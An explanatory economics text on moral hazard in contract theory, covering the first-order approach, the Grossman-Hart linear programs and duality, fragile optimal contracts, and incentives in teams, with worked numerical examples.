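Limited liability creates another exception. The proof requires lowering pay at some values of y, which is impossible where pay is already at its floor. Take the project that succeeds with probability 0.8 with effort and 0.3 without, where effort costs 10 and the cheapest contract is a bonus of 20 for success. Suppose an inspector can now sort failures into near misses and hopeless cases. Their probabilities are 0.15 and 0.05 with effort, and 0.2 and 0.5 without. A hopeless failure is ten times as likely without effort, so the inspector's report is very informative. But both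 kinds of failure are evidence against effort, and the agent already receives nothing for either, so the best contract is still a bonus of 20 for success. The report would have value if the agent received a wage that could be cut after a hopeless failure.

### When the first-order step fails

The pay formula and the proof of the informativeness principle both replace the agent's choice with its first-order condition. That condition holds wherever the slope of his expected utility with respect to his action is zero, which may be at his best choice, at a lower local maximum or at a minimum. *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999), which had circulated since 1975, showed that the first-order method can therefore give the wrong contract.

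Ke and Ryan (2018), in *A general solution method for moral hazard problems*, illustrate this with a simple problem in Mirrlees's style. The principal chooses a single number z instead of a payment rule, and the agent then chooses an action a between −2 and 2. Her payoff is za − 2a² and his is −za − (a² − 1)². If she relied on the agent's first-order condition, the principal would choose z = 3/2, expecting the agent to choose a = 1/2 and give her a payoff of 1/4. But at z = 3/2, a = 1/2 is a local minimum of the agent's payoff. He would choose about −1.15, and she would get about −4.4. Her best choice is z = 0, where he chooses 1 or −1 and she gets −2.

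The first-order approach is safe if the agent's expected utility is concave in effort under the contract it produces, because any effort level where the slope is zero is then the agent's best choice. Rogerson (1985), in *The First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, called the approach "generally invalid" but identified two conditions that together make it valid, the monotone likelihood ratio property and diminishing returns to effort in the chance of exceeding any given outcome.

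Diminishing returns of this kind are rare. If the outcome is effort plus noise, they require a noise density that never falls, as Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019) point out in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*. This rules out a bell curve, which falls after its peak. The repairman's exponential distribution does not have diminishing returns either. The chance that his machine runs for longer than 3 is 0.2% at an effort of 1/2, 5% at 1 and 13.5% at 3/2, so the second increase in effort adds more than the first.

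Jewitt (1988), in *Justifying the First-Order Approach to Principal-Agent Problems*, found Rogerson's condition too restrictive and offered alternatives. For a single outcome, his approach places a weaker condition on the technology but a stronger one on the contract. The average outcome, with every result above some cap counted as equal to the cap, must show diminishing returns to effort wherever the cap lies. The agent's utility from pay must also rise with the outcome at a rate that never increases. Kirkegaard (2013), in *Local Incentive Compatibility in Moral Hazard Problems*, compares this trade to the choice between two standard ways of ranking gambles. One ranking holds for everyone who likes money, and the other only for those who also dislike risk, so the second can rank more pairs of gambles. The repairman's problem meets Jewitt's conditions, because the capped average for a cap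 k is a(1 − e^(−k/a)), which has diminishing returns in a, and the repairman's utility from pay rises in a straight line with the outcome.

Jewitt's conditions can fail when pay has a floor. A contract that pays nothing up to a threshold and then starts to rise has a kink, where the agent's utility from pay goes from flat to rising. Removing the floor doesn't always help, because with normally distributed outcomes and logarithmic utility, no best contract then exists. Azevedo and Wolff point out that the first-order approach is only vacuously valid in such a case. Their own result allows for a floor when the agent has good enough alternatives to the job.

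Extra signals can also undermine the conditions. Jewitt observed that Rogerson's conditions do not carry over to a principal who sees more than one statistic. Conlon's *Two New Conditions Supporting the First-Order Approach to Multi-Signal Principal-Agent Problems* (2009) adds that diminishing returns must fail even for a single signal once it is very accurate. The probability that an almost perfect signal exceeds a given level jumps from near zero to near one as effort passes that level, so it cannot show diminishing returns. Kirkegaard found that many rough signals can be less of a problem than one precise signal. His conditions can hold for any number of independent signals, however precise they are together, if each meets Rogerson's requirement.

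When no such condition holds, the principal can add back some of the constraints that the first-order step removed. Mirrlees proposed keeping the first-order condition and also requiring that the agent not prefer any other effort where the slope of his utility is zero. But those efforts depend on the contract the principal is trying to find. Ke and Ryan show how to search for the one extra constraint that is hardest to satisfy, assuming the monotone likelihood ratio property. Azevedo and Wolff solve the first-order problem by computer, look for the agent's most profitable deviation, add a constraint against it and repeat. In their examples this takes between 3 and 14 milliseconds. This procedure can get stuck on a wrong answer, so they keep a slower method that is certain to find the best contract on a fixed grid of outcomes and actions.

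### Signals when large deviations matter

The informativeness principle has been influential well beyond theory. For example, researchers have judged whether chief executives' pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the executives' contracts ignore. Chaigneau and colleagues asked whether the principle still holds when the first-order approach is invalid.

It does not hold in its original form. In their example, a manager is supposed to invest in a project within the firm's expertise, but he could instead shirk or spend the firm's money on a far-fetched project that interests him. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about shirking. If the real temptation is the pet project, the record has no value, because he would work the same hours while wasting the money. The principal needs a signal about the deviation that her contract has to prevent.

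Even a signal that is informative about every possible deviation is not always worth using in the contract. In their counterexample, the agent has two ways to shirk, neither of which takes any effort, and the signal helps to tell each of them from real effort. If the project succeeds, one value of the signal is evidence against the first way of shirking, and the other value is equally strong evidence against the second. If the principal pays more for success with one value, she deters one kind of shirking but encourages the other to the same extent, so she does best to ignore the signal.

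The counterexample depends on an exact balance between the two temptations. With slightly different probabilities or costs, preventing one kind of shirking would matter more than preventing the other, and the principal could tilt pay against it. Chaigneau and colleagues prove that when the first best cannot be achieved, a signal that is informative about every deviation has value for all parameters except a set of measure zero, so parameters drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce an exception. Their theorem assumes a finite number of efforts and outcomes. It also assumes that the principal can raise or lower pay after any outcome, so it does not remove the exception that limited liability creates.

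## How did Grossman and Hart make the best contract computable?

The first-order approach can fail because it replaces all the agent's alternatives with one condition on small changes in effort. Grossman and Hart kept every alternative and split the principal's problem into two steps:

1. For each action i, find the cheapest contract that induces it, and call its expected cost C(i).
2. Choose the action with the largest Rᵢ − C(i), which is the expected reward minus the cheapest expected pay.

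The second step only requires comparing one number per action. The difficulty is in the first step, and Grossman and Hart removed it with a change of variable.

### Choosing utilities instead of payments

The project succeeds with probability 0.8 if the agent works and 0.3 if he doesn't. His utility from a payment t is now √t, and effort lowers his utility by 0.5. He works if the square root of his pay for success exceeds the square root of his pay for failure by at least 1.

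Payments of 1 for success and 0 for failure meet this condition, and so do payments of 9 and 4. But the contract halfway between them, 5 and 2, does not, because √5 − √2 is only 0.82. The set of contracts that induce effort is therefore not convex, and a search that improves a contract by small changes can stop before it reaches the best one.

We can average the utilities instead. The two contracts give the agent utilities of 1 and 0, and of 3 and 2. The averages are 2 and 1, which still differ by 1, so he works. Payments of only 4 and 1 provide these utilities, so the new contract is also cheaper than the halfway one.

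Grossman and Hart therefore let the principal choose the agent's utility uⱼ from pay in each outcome. If h(u) is the payment that gives him utility u, the first step becomes:

minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ h(uⱼ)

subject to Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) uⱼ ≥ cᵢ − cₖ for every other action k,

and Σⱼ qᵢⱼ uⱼ − cᵢ ≥ ū,

where ū is what the agent could get elsewhere. The constraints are linear in the uⱼ. The cost is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, because each extra unit of utility costs more than the last when the agent is risk-averse. In a convex problem of this kind, a contract that no small change can improve is the best contract overall, and standard algorithms find it.

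If ū is 1 in the example, the cheapest contract that induces effort gives utilities of 1.7 for success and 0.7 for failure, through payments of 2.89 and 0.49. It costs 2.41 on average, while a flat wage would cost 2.25 for visible effort and 1 for no effort. In the second step, the principal compares the extra cost of inducing effort, 1.41, with the extra expected reward, which is half the value of success. She pays for effort if success is worth at least 2.82, or at least 2.5 if she can see the effort.

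The change of variable requires that the agent's preferences among gambles over money do not depend on his action. Effort can subtract from his utility or rescale it, but it cannot, for instance, make him more cautious about money. Like Holmström, Grossman and Hart assume that every outcome is possible under every action. Their main analysis also assumes the principal is risk-neutral, though Stole notes that many of the results carry over to a risk-averse one.

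### What shape does pay take?

With a finite list of actions, the best contract satisfies a version of Holmström's formula:

1/U′(tⱼ) = λ + Σₖ μₖ (1 − qₖⱼ/qᵢⱼ).

Each alternative action k has its own multiplier μₖ, which can be positive only if the agent is indifferent between k and the intended action i. A positive μₖ lowers pay at outcomes that are more likely under k than under i, and raises it at outcomes that are less likely. Holmström's formula has one likelihood ratio, but this one can combine several, and one ratio can raise pay at an outcome where another lowers it.

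Very little therefore holds in general. Grossman and Hart prove that under the best contract, neither the agent's pay nor the amount the principal keeps can fall with every improvement in the outcome. If pay did, the principal would keep more from every better outcome. She could then raise the agent's utility slightly where she keeps a lot and lower it where she keeps little, in proportion to what she keeps, so that his original action still gives him the same expected utility. If this makes him change his action, he can only move to one that was at least as profitable for her under the old contract. His pay also becomes less risky, so it costs her less. The original contract was therefore not the best.

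When there are only two possible outcomes, this result is enough to show that the agent is paid more for the better one, but with three or more, pay can rise between some outcomes and fall between others as the outcomes improve.

The monotone likelihood ratio property ensures that pay rises with the outcome if there are only two actions. If there are more, the agent may also be tempted to work harder than the principal wants. To discourage that, she has to pay less for the best outcomes, which harder work makes more likely. Grossman and Hart showed that pay still rises if the distribution function also satisfies the condition of diminishing returns to effort, because the principal then only has to deter the agent from working less.

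They gave an example to show that the likelihood ratio property is not enough by itself. Three actions, in order of effort, lead to a bad, a middling and a good outcome with these probabilities:

- low effort: 2/3, 1/4 and 1/12
- medium effort: 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3
- high effort: 1/12, 1/4 and 2/3

The cheapest contract for medium effort pays the agent about 0, 0.94 and 0.77 for the bad, middling and good outcomes, so the agent earns less for the good outcome than for the middling one. The example is flawed because the principal would never choose medium effort, as Monahan and Vemuri (1987) found in *Monotonicity of Second-Best Optimal Contracts*. The cheapest contracts for low, medium and high effort cost her 0.03, 0.57 and 0.74. She prefers medium to high effort only if high effort adds no more than 0.17 to her expected reward. With these probabilities, moving from low to medium effort adds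 at most 4/3 as much as moving from medium to high, so it would then add at most 0.23. Medium effort costs her 0.54 more than low effort, so she would prefer low effort.

Monahan and Vemuri then proved that with three outcomes, the likelihood ratio property ensures that pay rises with the outcome in the contract the principal actually chooses. They conjectured that this holds for any finite number of outcomes. Ke and Ryan (2017), in *Monotonicity of optimal contracts without the first-order approach*, describe the property as insufficient for finitely many outcomes, but prove that it suffices for a continuous range of outcomes under some technical assumptions. They attribute the difference to the principal's greater freedom to adjust pay when outcomes are continuous.

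### One linear program per action

If the agent is risk neutral, utility is money and the cost is linear too. With limited liability in place of the participation constraint, the first step becomes a linear program:

minimise Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

subject to Σⱼ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) tⱼ ≥ cᵢ − cₖ for every other action k,

and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The principal solves one such program for each action and picks the action that gives her the highest expected profit. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even with many actions and outcomes.

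Every linear program has a companion, called its dual. Here it is:

maximise Σₖ μₖ (cᵢ − cₖ)

subject to Σₖ μₖ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ qᵢⱼ for every outcome j,

and μₖ ≥ 0 for every other action k.

The variable μₖ measures how much the expected payment would rise per small unit reduction in the agent's cost of action k. The constraint for outcome j requires the incentive value of an extra dollar paid at that outcome to be at most its expected cost, qᵢⱼ.

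Any prices that meet these constraints give a lower bound on what the principal must pay. Multiplying each incentive constraint by its μₖ and adding the results gives an inequality whose right side is the dual's objective. The left side is a weighted sum of the payments tⱼ. The dual constraints limit each weight to at most qᵢⱼ, so this sum is at most the expected payment. If some contract induces the action, linear programming duality implies that the best such bound equals the lowest possible expected payment. The principal can therefore prove that a contract is the cheapest by finding prices whose bound equals its expected payment.

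The program also limits how many outcomes the contract has to reward. Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018), in *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, show that with n actions there is a cheapest contract with at most n − 1 positive payments, however many outcomes there are. With two actions, one payment is enough, and it goes to the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. Unlike a risk-averse agent, who would want his pay spread over more outcomes, a risk-neutral agent doesn't mind if it all depends on one.

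### Which actions can a contract induce?

For some actions, the linear program has no solution, which means no contract can induce them. Hermalin and Katz showed in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability* (1991) that an action can be induced if and only if no random mixture of the other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes at a lower average cost to the agent.

The test fails in an earlier example, where three effort levels cost 0, 1 and 2 and lead to success with probability 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. An agent who chooses the lowest level three times out of four and the highest level otherwise also succeeds with probability 0.3, but his average cost is 0.5 instead of 1. Every contract gives him the same expected pay for this mixture as for the middle level. The mixture is therefore better for him than the middle level, and so is at least one of the two levels in it, so no contract can make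 him choose the middle level.

Duality gives the converse, that every action which passes the test can be induced. The dual always has a solution, since all the prices can be zero. The original program therefore has no solution exactly when the dual's objective can grow without limit. For that, there must be nonnegative numbers μₖ with

Σₖ μₖ (qᵢⱼ − qₖⱼ) ≤ 0 for every outcome j, and Σₖ μₖ (cᵢ − cₖ) > 0,

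because the principal could then multiply them by any factor. Each action's probabilities add up to 1, so the left sides of the first condition add up to zero over all outcomes. None of them is positive, so all of them must be zero. Dividing the μₖ by their sum turns them into the weights of a mixture, and this mixture has the same outcome probabilities as action i and a lower average cost. An action that cannot be induced therefore always fails the test.

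Limited liability doesn't change which actions the principal can induce. If a contract with negative payments induces an action, the principal can add the same amount to every payment until none is negative. The agent's incentives stay the same, although his pay goes up.

### An example with three actions

Dütting and colleagues use the following example in their survey. The first three columns of numbers give the probabilities of outcomes worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

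| Action | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 7 | Effort cost | Expected reward | Cheapest expected pay | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

The best contract pays 3 for the top outcome and nothing for the others. Under this contract, the agent's expected gains are:

- action 1: 0
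- action 2: 3 × 1/2 − 1 = 0.5
- action 3: 3 × 5/6 − 2 = 0.5

The agent prefers action 3 to action 1 and is indifferent between actions 3 and 2, so both incentive constraints hold. He chooses action 3 under the usual assumption about ties. The principal expects 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

The dual confirms that she cannot induce action 3 for less. We can set the dual variable for action 1 to zero, because that action does not tempt the agent, and the one for action 2 to 2.5. The left side of the top outcome's constraint is then 2.5 × (5/6 − 1/2) = 5/6, which equals the limit. The other two constraints also hold, because the left side is negative for the middle outcome and both sides are zero for the worst. The objective is 2.5 × (2 − 1) = 2.5, so no contract that induces action 3 costs less than 2.5.

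For action 2, a payment of 2 for the top outcome is enough. It gives the agent 0 from action 1, 0 from action 2 and −1/3 from action 3. The principal pays 1 on average, which equals the cost of the agent's effort, so she could not pay less. She earns 3.5 from action 3, 3 from action 2 and nothing from action 1, so action 3 is the best choice. If she could see the agent's action, she would earn 4 from action 3. The difference of 0.5 is the agent's rent.

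A linear contract with share α gives the agent 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2 from the three actions. He switches to action 2 when α reaches 1/4 and to action 3 when it reaches 1/2. The principal keeps 3/4 of 4 in the first case and 1/2 of 6 in the second, so she earns 3 either way. Any other share earns her less.

The linear contract costs more because it must pay for the middle outcome. With a share of 1/2, the payments are 0, 0.5 and 3.5. The middle outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so the payment of 0.5 makes action 2 more attractive to the agent, and the principal must pay more for the top outcome to offset this. In other settings, the gap between the best contract and the best linear one can be far wider.

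### Why a better outcome can pay less

The best contract in that example pays the most for the best outcome, but Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen give another example where the best contract does not. The heading of each middle column is the reward from that outcome, and the last row gives the best contract, which induces action 3.

| Action | Effort cost | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Expected reward |
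|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 3.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 4.99 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 5.09 |
| Payment | | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The likelihood ratio property holds for every pair of actions, yet pay peaks at 5 and falls to zero at 5.2. The agent is indifferent between action 3 and each of his three alternatives. The principal has to stop him from both slacking and choosing action 4, which would cost him 0.2 more than action 3 and bring her only 0.1 more.

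A result of 5 is equally likely under actions 3 and 4 and less likely under the easier actions. Paying for it discourages slacking without encouraging action 4, so the contract attaches most of the pay to that result. A result of 5.2 is possible only under action 4, so paying for it could only encourage the agent to overwork. A result of 5.1 is also more likely under action 4, but the small payment for 4.9, which never happens under action 4, helps to offset the encouragement to overwork that comes from paying for 5.1.

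This contract earns the principal 2.95. If pay could never fall as the outcome improved, she would do best to pay 8.8 for an outcome of 5.2 and nothing otherwise. The agent would then choose action 4 at an expected pay of 2.2, and she would earn 2.89. Letting pay fall as the outcome improves therefore gains her only about 2%.

The principal may have to give that up anyway if the agent can throw output away. Trade among agents restricts her further. In Stole's example, a large group of sharecroppers can exchange crops with one another before reporting their harvests. They would move output to whoever gets the most for it, so only a linear contract would work.

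### Why small errors matter

The cheapest contract that gets the agent to take a costly action always leaves him indifferent between that action and at least one other. If he strictly preferred it to all the others, the principal could pay him a little less and he would still choose it. A small change in the contract could therefore make him switch to another action.

In the example with rewards of 0, 1 and 7, suppose that action 3 really leads to the top outcome with probability 0.83 instead of 0.8333, and to the middle outcome otherwise. Under the payment of 3, the agent now gains 0.49 from action 3 and 0.5 from action 2, so he switches to action 2. An error of a third of a percentage point therefore reduces the principal's profit from 3.5 to 2.5.

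A linear contract with a share of 1/2 has the same weakness, and the principal's profit would drop from 3 to 2. But the principal can find the best linear contract from only the expected rewards and the costs, while finding the best contract overall also requires the probability of every outcome under every action.

The payments themselves can also jump when the probabilities change slightly. Calling on regular customers costs the salesman 1 in effort and doubles his chance of a 5 from 0.3 to 0.6 and his chance of a 10 from 0.1 to 0.2, so the two results are equally good evidence that he made the calls. If his chances without the calls are instead 0.301 for a 5 and 0.099 for a 10, the best contract pays 9.90 for a 10 and nothing for a 5. If they are 0.299 and 0.101, it pays 3.32 for a 5 and nothing for a 10.

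Rare outcomes make this worse, because they can be strong evidence of effort and yet be hard to estimate. In the earlier example, effort costs the risk-neutral agent 10 and raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose one kind of success is spectacular but worth no more than any other, and has a probability of 1% with effort and 0.1% without. Its likelihood ratio is 10, so the best contract pays a bonus of 1,111 for that outcome alone. This costs 11.1 on average, compared with 16 for a bonus on any success.

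But the principal has to know the figure of 0.1%. If she watched 1,000 idle agents, there would be a 37% chance of her seeing no spectacular success. She might then conclude that it never happens without effort and set the bonus at 1,000. Effort would raise the agent's expected pay by only 9, which is less than the effort costs him, so he would stay idle.

The principal can protect herself by paying more than the minimum. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) studies an agent who may choose any action whose payoff to him is within δ of the best he can get. In one of its examples, the principal's best guaranteed profit is exactly δ less than the total gain from the project. The proofs move every payment a small fraction of the way towards the full reward. This increases the agent's gain from each action by that fraction of the principal's profit from it, which gives him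 more reason to choose the actions she prefers.

Moving the payments of 0, 0 and 3 a tenth of the way towards 0, 1 and 7 gives 0, 0.1 and 3.4. The agent now gains 0.85 from action 3 and 0.75 from action 2. He keeps choosing action 3 as long as its chance of the top outcome is at least 80.3%. If the principal's original estimate is right, her expected profit is 3.15, which is a tenth less than the best contract would earn her but more than the 3 from a linear contract.

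## What changes when several agents share one outcome?

A poor result is evidence about an agent's effort when he works alone, but when several agents produce it together, it may not show whose effort fell short. An agent who slacks may also bear only part of the loss. Holmström's 1982 paper, *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that these problems can cause losses even if luck plays no part in the outcome and every agent is risk neutral and can afford to pay fines. Under those conditions, hidden effort would do no harm with a single agent.

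### Why sharing the output leads to free riding

Suppose n agents choose efforts a₁ to aₙ, which together produce an output x, measured in money. Everyone can see x, but no one can prove who did how much. Agent i bears a cost cᵢ(aᵢ) and receives a payment tᵢ(x). If the agents own the business and divide exactly what they produce, the payments always add up to x, which economists call budget balance.

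The efficient efforts maximise output minus the sum of the costs, so each agent should work until a little more effort would cost him as much as it adds to output. Left to himself, he stops when the extra effort would cost him as much as it adds to his own pay. He makes the efficient effort only if his pay rises by a full dollar for every extra dollar of output. For all n agents to do so, their total pay would have to rise by n dollars for every extra dollar of output, but budget balance lets it rise by only one. So if the sharing rule is smooth, efficient effort is never a Nash equilibrium.

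For example, suppose output is the sum of the agents' efforts, and an effort of a costs an agent a²/2. The efficient effort is 1, because at that point a little more effort costs as much as it produces. If n agents share the output equally, each receives 1/n of what he adds, so he stops at an effort of 1/n.

| Number of agents | Effort of each with equal shares | Output | Total gain with equal shares | Total gain with efficient effort |
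|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |

Output stays at 1 however many agents join. Unequal shares don't raise it, because an agent with a share αᵢ makes an effort of αᵢ and the shares sum to 1. The total cost of effort is lowest when the shares are equal. Each agent would do better working alone, for a gain of 0.5. The example leaves out whatever makes a team worth forming, such as a job that nobody can do alone.

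The agents could also try a rule with jumps, under which everyone's pay drops sharply if output falls below a target. The argument from slopes doesn't cover such rules, but *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's paper, gives a full proof that does. In the two-agent case, efficient output is 2. Suppose output is only 1.9. Either agent could have caused the shortfall by cutting his effort from 1 to 0.9, which would have saved him 0.095. Nobody can tell which of them did it, so to deter both, the rule has to reduce each agent's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. But the agents have to divide all the output between them, so their total pay falls by only 0.1.

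### When output reveals who slacked

The proof works only if every agent can cause the same small shortfall. Legros and Matthews (1993) found the exact condition under which a partnership can be fully efficient. Many partnerships meet it, including almost all in which each partner has a finite number of possible efforts.

To see why a finite list helps, suppose each of two agents either works, at a cost of 0.8, or does nothing. If each agent's work adds 1 to output, an output of 1 shows that one of them was idle but not which one. Deterring both would require total pay to fall by at least 1.6, but output falls by only 1. Now suppose agent 2's work adds 1.1 instead. Output is 2.1 if both work, 1.1 if only agent 2 works and 1 if only agent 1 works, so it shows who was idle. The partners can split 2.1 equally and give any lower output to the one who worked. If the other partner works, each gets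 1.05 − 0.8 = 0.25 from working and nothing from being idle. Legros (1989) pointed out in his doctoral thesis, *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*, that it is enough to identify one partner who did not slack, because that partner can collect the fines from the others.

Partnerships can also be efficient when output depends only on the lowest effort, which economists call a Leontief technology. Suppose output is twice the smaller of two efforts, and effort costs a²/2 as before. The efficient effort is again 1, but an agent who cuts his effort slightly from that level now reduces output by twice the cut. Half of that loss falls on him, which is enough to deter him, so equal shares can sustain the efficient effort.

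### Can an outsider restore the incentive?

In the additive example, the agents could promise each other a group bonus. Each receives 1 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An agent who slacks then loses the bonus but saves at most 0.5 in effort, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. If both make the efficient effort, they divide all of the output.

If output is 1.9, the two agents would prefer to share it, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters them. Holmström's solution was a principal who owns the output, pays the bonuses and keeps whatever is left. Her only role in his model is to break the budget constraint, whereas Alchian and Demsetz had argued in 1972 that a team needs an owner to monitor its members. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sees the need to break that constraint as a reason for firms to have outside owners and outside finance.

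The principal can also add money by paying each of the two agents the whole output and charging each a fixed fee of 1. Each agent then makes the efficient effort, as a risk-neutral agent who had bought the project would, provided he can afford the fee. If both do, the principal pays out 4 and takes in 4, made up of 2 in output and 2 in fees.

Under both arrangements, the principal gains when the team does badly. If output falls by 0.1 under the fee arrangement, she has 0.1 less to sell but pays out 0.2 less. Under the group bonus, she keeps nothing if output is 2 and 1.9 if output is 1.9. She could secretly pay one agent 1 to cut his effort to 0.9. He would save a little effort, she would be left with 0.9, and the other agent would work unpaid. Smaller bonuses don't solve the problem, because they must exceed 0.5 each to cover the cost of effort, so the principal still keeps less than 1 when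 the team succeeds.

Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argued that this temptation could make the arrangement "incredible". They used it to explain why firms rely much more on supervision than on budget-breaking, although supervision uses up resources. Gaynor (1989), in *The presence of moral hazard in budget breaking*, worked out when the principal can cheat and designed a payment scheme for her that removes her incentive to cheat. Legros instead doubted whether partners would give up their claim to the profits at all. He noted that real partnerships, such as law firms, generally share all their profit among the partners.

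### How can partners get close to efficiency on their own?

Legros and Matthews proved that a large class of partnerships with smooth technologies can get nearly the efficient result without an outsider. In their scheme, one partner occasionally slacks on purpose, which makes slacking by the others easier to detect.

In the two-agent example, suppose agent 2 always makes an effort of 1, while agent 1 makes an effort of 1 with probability 0.99 and none with probability 0.01. Output is usually 2 and occasionally 1. Output can be below 1 only if agent 2 slacks, so the partners can agree that agent 2 will pay agent 1 a large fine whenever it is.

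The rest of the sharing rule must make agent 1 willing to take either action the scheme requires. He receives 0.5 + (x − 1)²/2 for outputs between 1 and 2, and 1 for outputs above 2. Agent 2 gets the remainder. If agent 2 exerts effort 1, agent 1's pay rises exactly as fast as his cost of effort, up to the efficient level. So he nets 0.5 whether he works or not, and less if his effort exceeds 1.

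Apart from the fine, agent 2 could gain about 0.25 by roughly halving his effort. He is caught only when agent 1 also slacks, which happens 1% of the time, so the fine has to be about 25, more than twelve times the efficient output. The total gain is 0.995, compared with 0.75 under equal shares and 1 under efficient effort. If agent 1 slacks 10% of the time, the fine can fall to about 2.6, but the total gain drops to 0.95.

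How close the partners can get to efficiency therefore depends on how large a fine they can bear, and Legros and Matthews found that this holds in general. No one pays the fine as long as both follow the scheme. But if luck affected output, agent 2 might have to pay it after a bad month despite following the scheme. Legros and Matsushima (1991) worked out when a partnership can be efficient even though output is random. They found that if the partners' liability is limited, whether the partnership can be efficient depends on the total they can pay, not on how much each can pay.

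### What does luck do to group incentives?

A group bonus is much less effective when even an honest team can miss the target. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* concludes that teams may then have to be smaller than would otherwise be efficient. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, also found that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only joint output. They reported that US survey data were consistent with this.

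Risk aversion can make random punishment an effective incentive for a team. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, studied a "massacre" contract that fines all agents but one when output is too low. The spared agent can collect the others' fines, so the contract balances the budget. That agent has to be chosen at random, because anyone who knew he would be spared would gain from low output. This lottery can be much worse for a risk-averse agent than an equal share of the low output, though it is no worse for a risk-neutral one. Rasmusen showed that, with risk-averse agents, the threat can produce the first best in more cases than any other contract that balances the budget.

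If the principal can measure each agent's output separately, having several agents can help. Holmström's 1982 paper showed that when the same luck affects them all, each agent's result provides useful information about the others' luck, so the principal should compare their results.

### How do separate efforts combine into one success?

In Holmström's basic team model, output can be any amount of money and the aim is to maximise the total gain. In *Combinatorial Agency* (2006), Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan studied projects that either succeed or fail, with a principal who wants to maximise her own profit. One of their examples is a message that passes through a computer network whose links belong to different owners. The sender can see whether the message arrived but not how much priority each owner gave it.

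Each agent is responsible for one part of the project. His part succeeds with probability q₁ if he makes an effort and q₀ if he doesn't, independently of the other parts. A rule called the technology determines whether the project succeeds, based on which parts succeeded. Under the AND technology, every part has to succeed, as when a message must cross several links in a row. Under the OR technology, one success is enough, as when someone sends a message along several parallel routes.

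If m of the n agents in the project work, the probability of success is

- AND: f(S) = q₁ᵐ q₀ⁿ⁻ᵐ
- OR: f(S) = 1 − (1 − q₁)ᵐ (1 − q₀)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

The OR formula is 1 minus the probability that every part fails. For two agents with q₁ = 3/4 and q₀ = 1/4, the probabilities are as follows.

| Who works | Both parts succeed | Only part 1 succeeds | Only part 2 succeeds | Neither succeeds | f(S) under AND | f(S) under OR |
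|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 7/16 |
| Agent 1 | 3/16 | 9/16 | 1/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 13/16 |
| Agent 2 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 13/16 |
| Both | 9/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/16 | 9/16 | 15/16 |

The two technologies have the same middle columns and differ only in what counts as success. Under AND, an agent's effort adds 2/16 to the probability of success if the other agent is idle and 6/16 if the other is working, so the agents are complements. Under OR, it adds 6/16 if the other is idle and 2/16 if the other is working, so they are substitutes.

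### How does the best team grow with the project's value?

If success is worth v to the principal, the expected reward from a team S is v·f(S). The agents are risk neutral, and effort costs each of them 1. Payments can't be negative, and the principal can pay only for the success of the whole project. As in the single-agent case, each working agent needs a bonus equal to his cost divided by what his effort adds to the probability of success.

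| Agents at work | Total bonus under AND | Principal's profit under AND | Total bonus under OR | Principal's profit under OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | v/16 | 0 | 7v/16 |
| One | 8 | 3v/16 − 1.5 | 2.67 | 13v/16 − 2.17 |
| Both | 5.33 | 9v/16 − 3 | 16 | 15v/16 − 15 |

Under AND, two agents cost less per success than one, because each makes the other's effort more effective. The principal hires nobody if v is below 6 and both agents if it is above 6. She never hires just one, because that beats hiring nobody only when v is above 12, where hiring both is far better.

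Under OR, the principal hires one agent when v exceeds 52/9, or about 5.8, and both only when v exceeds 308/3, or about 103. (The 2006 paper gives the second figure as 128/3 because it counts only one of the two bonuses.) If she could see effort, she would hire both when v exceeded 8. The second agent is expensive because he adds little to the probability of success. His work also reduces the effect of the first agent's effort, so the first agent's bonus has to triple.

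In both cases the principal gets v minus the bonuses if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. She hires a team only if v exceeds the bonuses, so, unlike Holmström's budget-breaker, she never gains from a failure.

Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues (2012) proved in *Combinatorial agency* that the two-agent pattern holds for any number of identical agents. As v rises, the best team under AND jumps from nobody to everybody at a single value of v, while under OR it grows by one agent at a time.

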